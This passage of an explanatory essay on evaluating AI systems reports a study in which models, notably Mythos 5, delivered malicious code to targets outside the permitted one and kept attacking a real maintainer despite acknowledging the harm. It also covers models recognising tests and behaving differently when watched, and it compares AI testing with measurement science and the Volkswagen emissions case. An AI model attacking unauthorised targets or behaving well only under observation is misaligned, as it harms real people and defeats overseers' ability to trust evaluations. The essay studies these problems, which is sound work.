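Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues followed up the July incident for AISI with 100 simulated hacking challenges (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to a different target. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

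The later Anthropic models were also much more likely to reason that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues themselves are more cautious, saying they can't confidently credit better alignment because awareness rose at the same time.

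Passing a test is much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognised the test. If a model behaves well in 100 scenarios and recognises none of them, its true rate of bad behaviour is below 3% with 95% confidence. If it recognised 90 of them and behaved well for that reason, only the other ten are informative, and the limit rises to 26%. If it recognised all 100 and behaved well for that reason, the test sets no limit. The 26% limit holds only if the examiners know which ten scenarios the model did not recognise and those ten are otherwise typical.

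Examiners often don't know whether a model has recognised a test. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that a model can do this without writing that it has. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its newer model Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit is as informative as it looks if the model would have behaved well in all of those 43% anyway, but much too optimistic if it did so only because it recognised the test.

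A model can also behave worse in a test because it believes that nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such failures as important evidence. A model that attacks only people it believes are simulated is dangerous if it often mistakes real people for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

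Starting from a real case can make tests more realistic, as when imaging researchers insert an artificial nodule into a real patient's scan. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July incident and edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked directly it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

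### Is there anything to measure?

Measurement science can serve as a model because it has never depended on an expert who knows the answer. Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature, and radiomics researchers learned much about texture features that have no true value. TASTE followed the same approach by measuring how much the experts disagreed before using them to judge AI.

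Engineers have also dealt with machines that behave differently during tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and limit pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment on cars in ordinary traffic. Developers can similarly check a random sample of what their AI does in real use. This will be harder than checking exhaust, because a harmful action may look like legitimate work and a capable model may detect the monitoring.

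The argument against carrying these methods over is that they all need a defined quantity. A millilitre of kidney means the same thing for every patient, but nobody has defined a unit of research quality. Baig and colleagues say that human judgement has to serve as the truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, so the test can't show when an AI's judgement is better than a human's. Breaking an open-ended output into measurable parts doesn't fully solve this. A company can measure whether software is fast and passes its tests, but if it rewards AI only for those things, it may get software that nobody can maintain.

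Both sides are partly right, and the discussions in TASTE give a rough idea of how much of the problem each describes. Baig and colleagues attribute 32% of the researchers' disagreements to misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work, which a better procedure could reduce. Another 23% arose from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, which experiments could settle. But 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, and no instrument can determine whose weighting is correct. These figures come from ten people judging proposals for short projects. Differences in values would probably matter more in deciding what a whole field should work on.

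Even the factual disagreements will stay unsettled unless someone runs the experiments. Funders rarely find out how a rejected proposal would have turned out, just as doctors rarely use a pressure wire to check the arteries of patients whose scans look normal. Funding a few randomly chosen rejected proposals would show whether an AI or a panel of experts was right to reject them.
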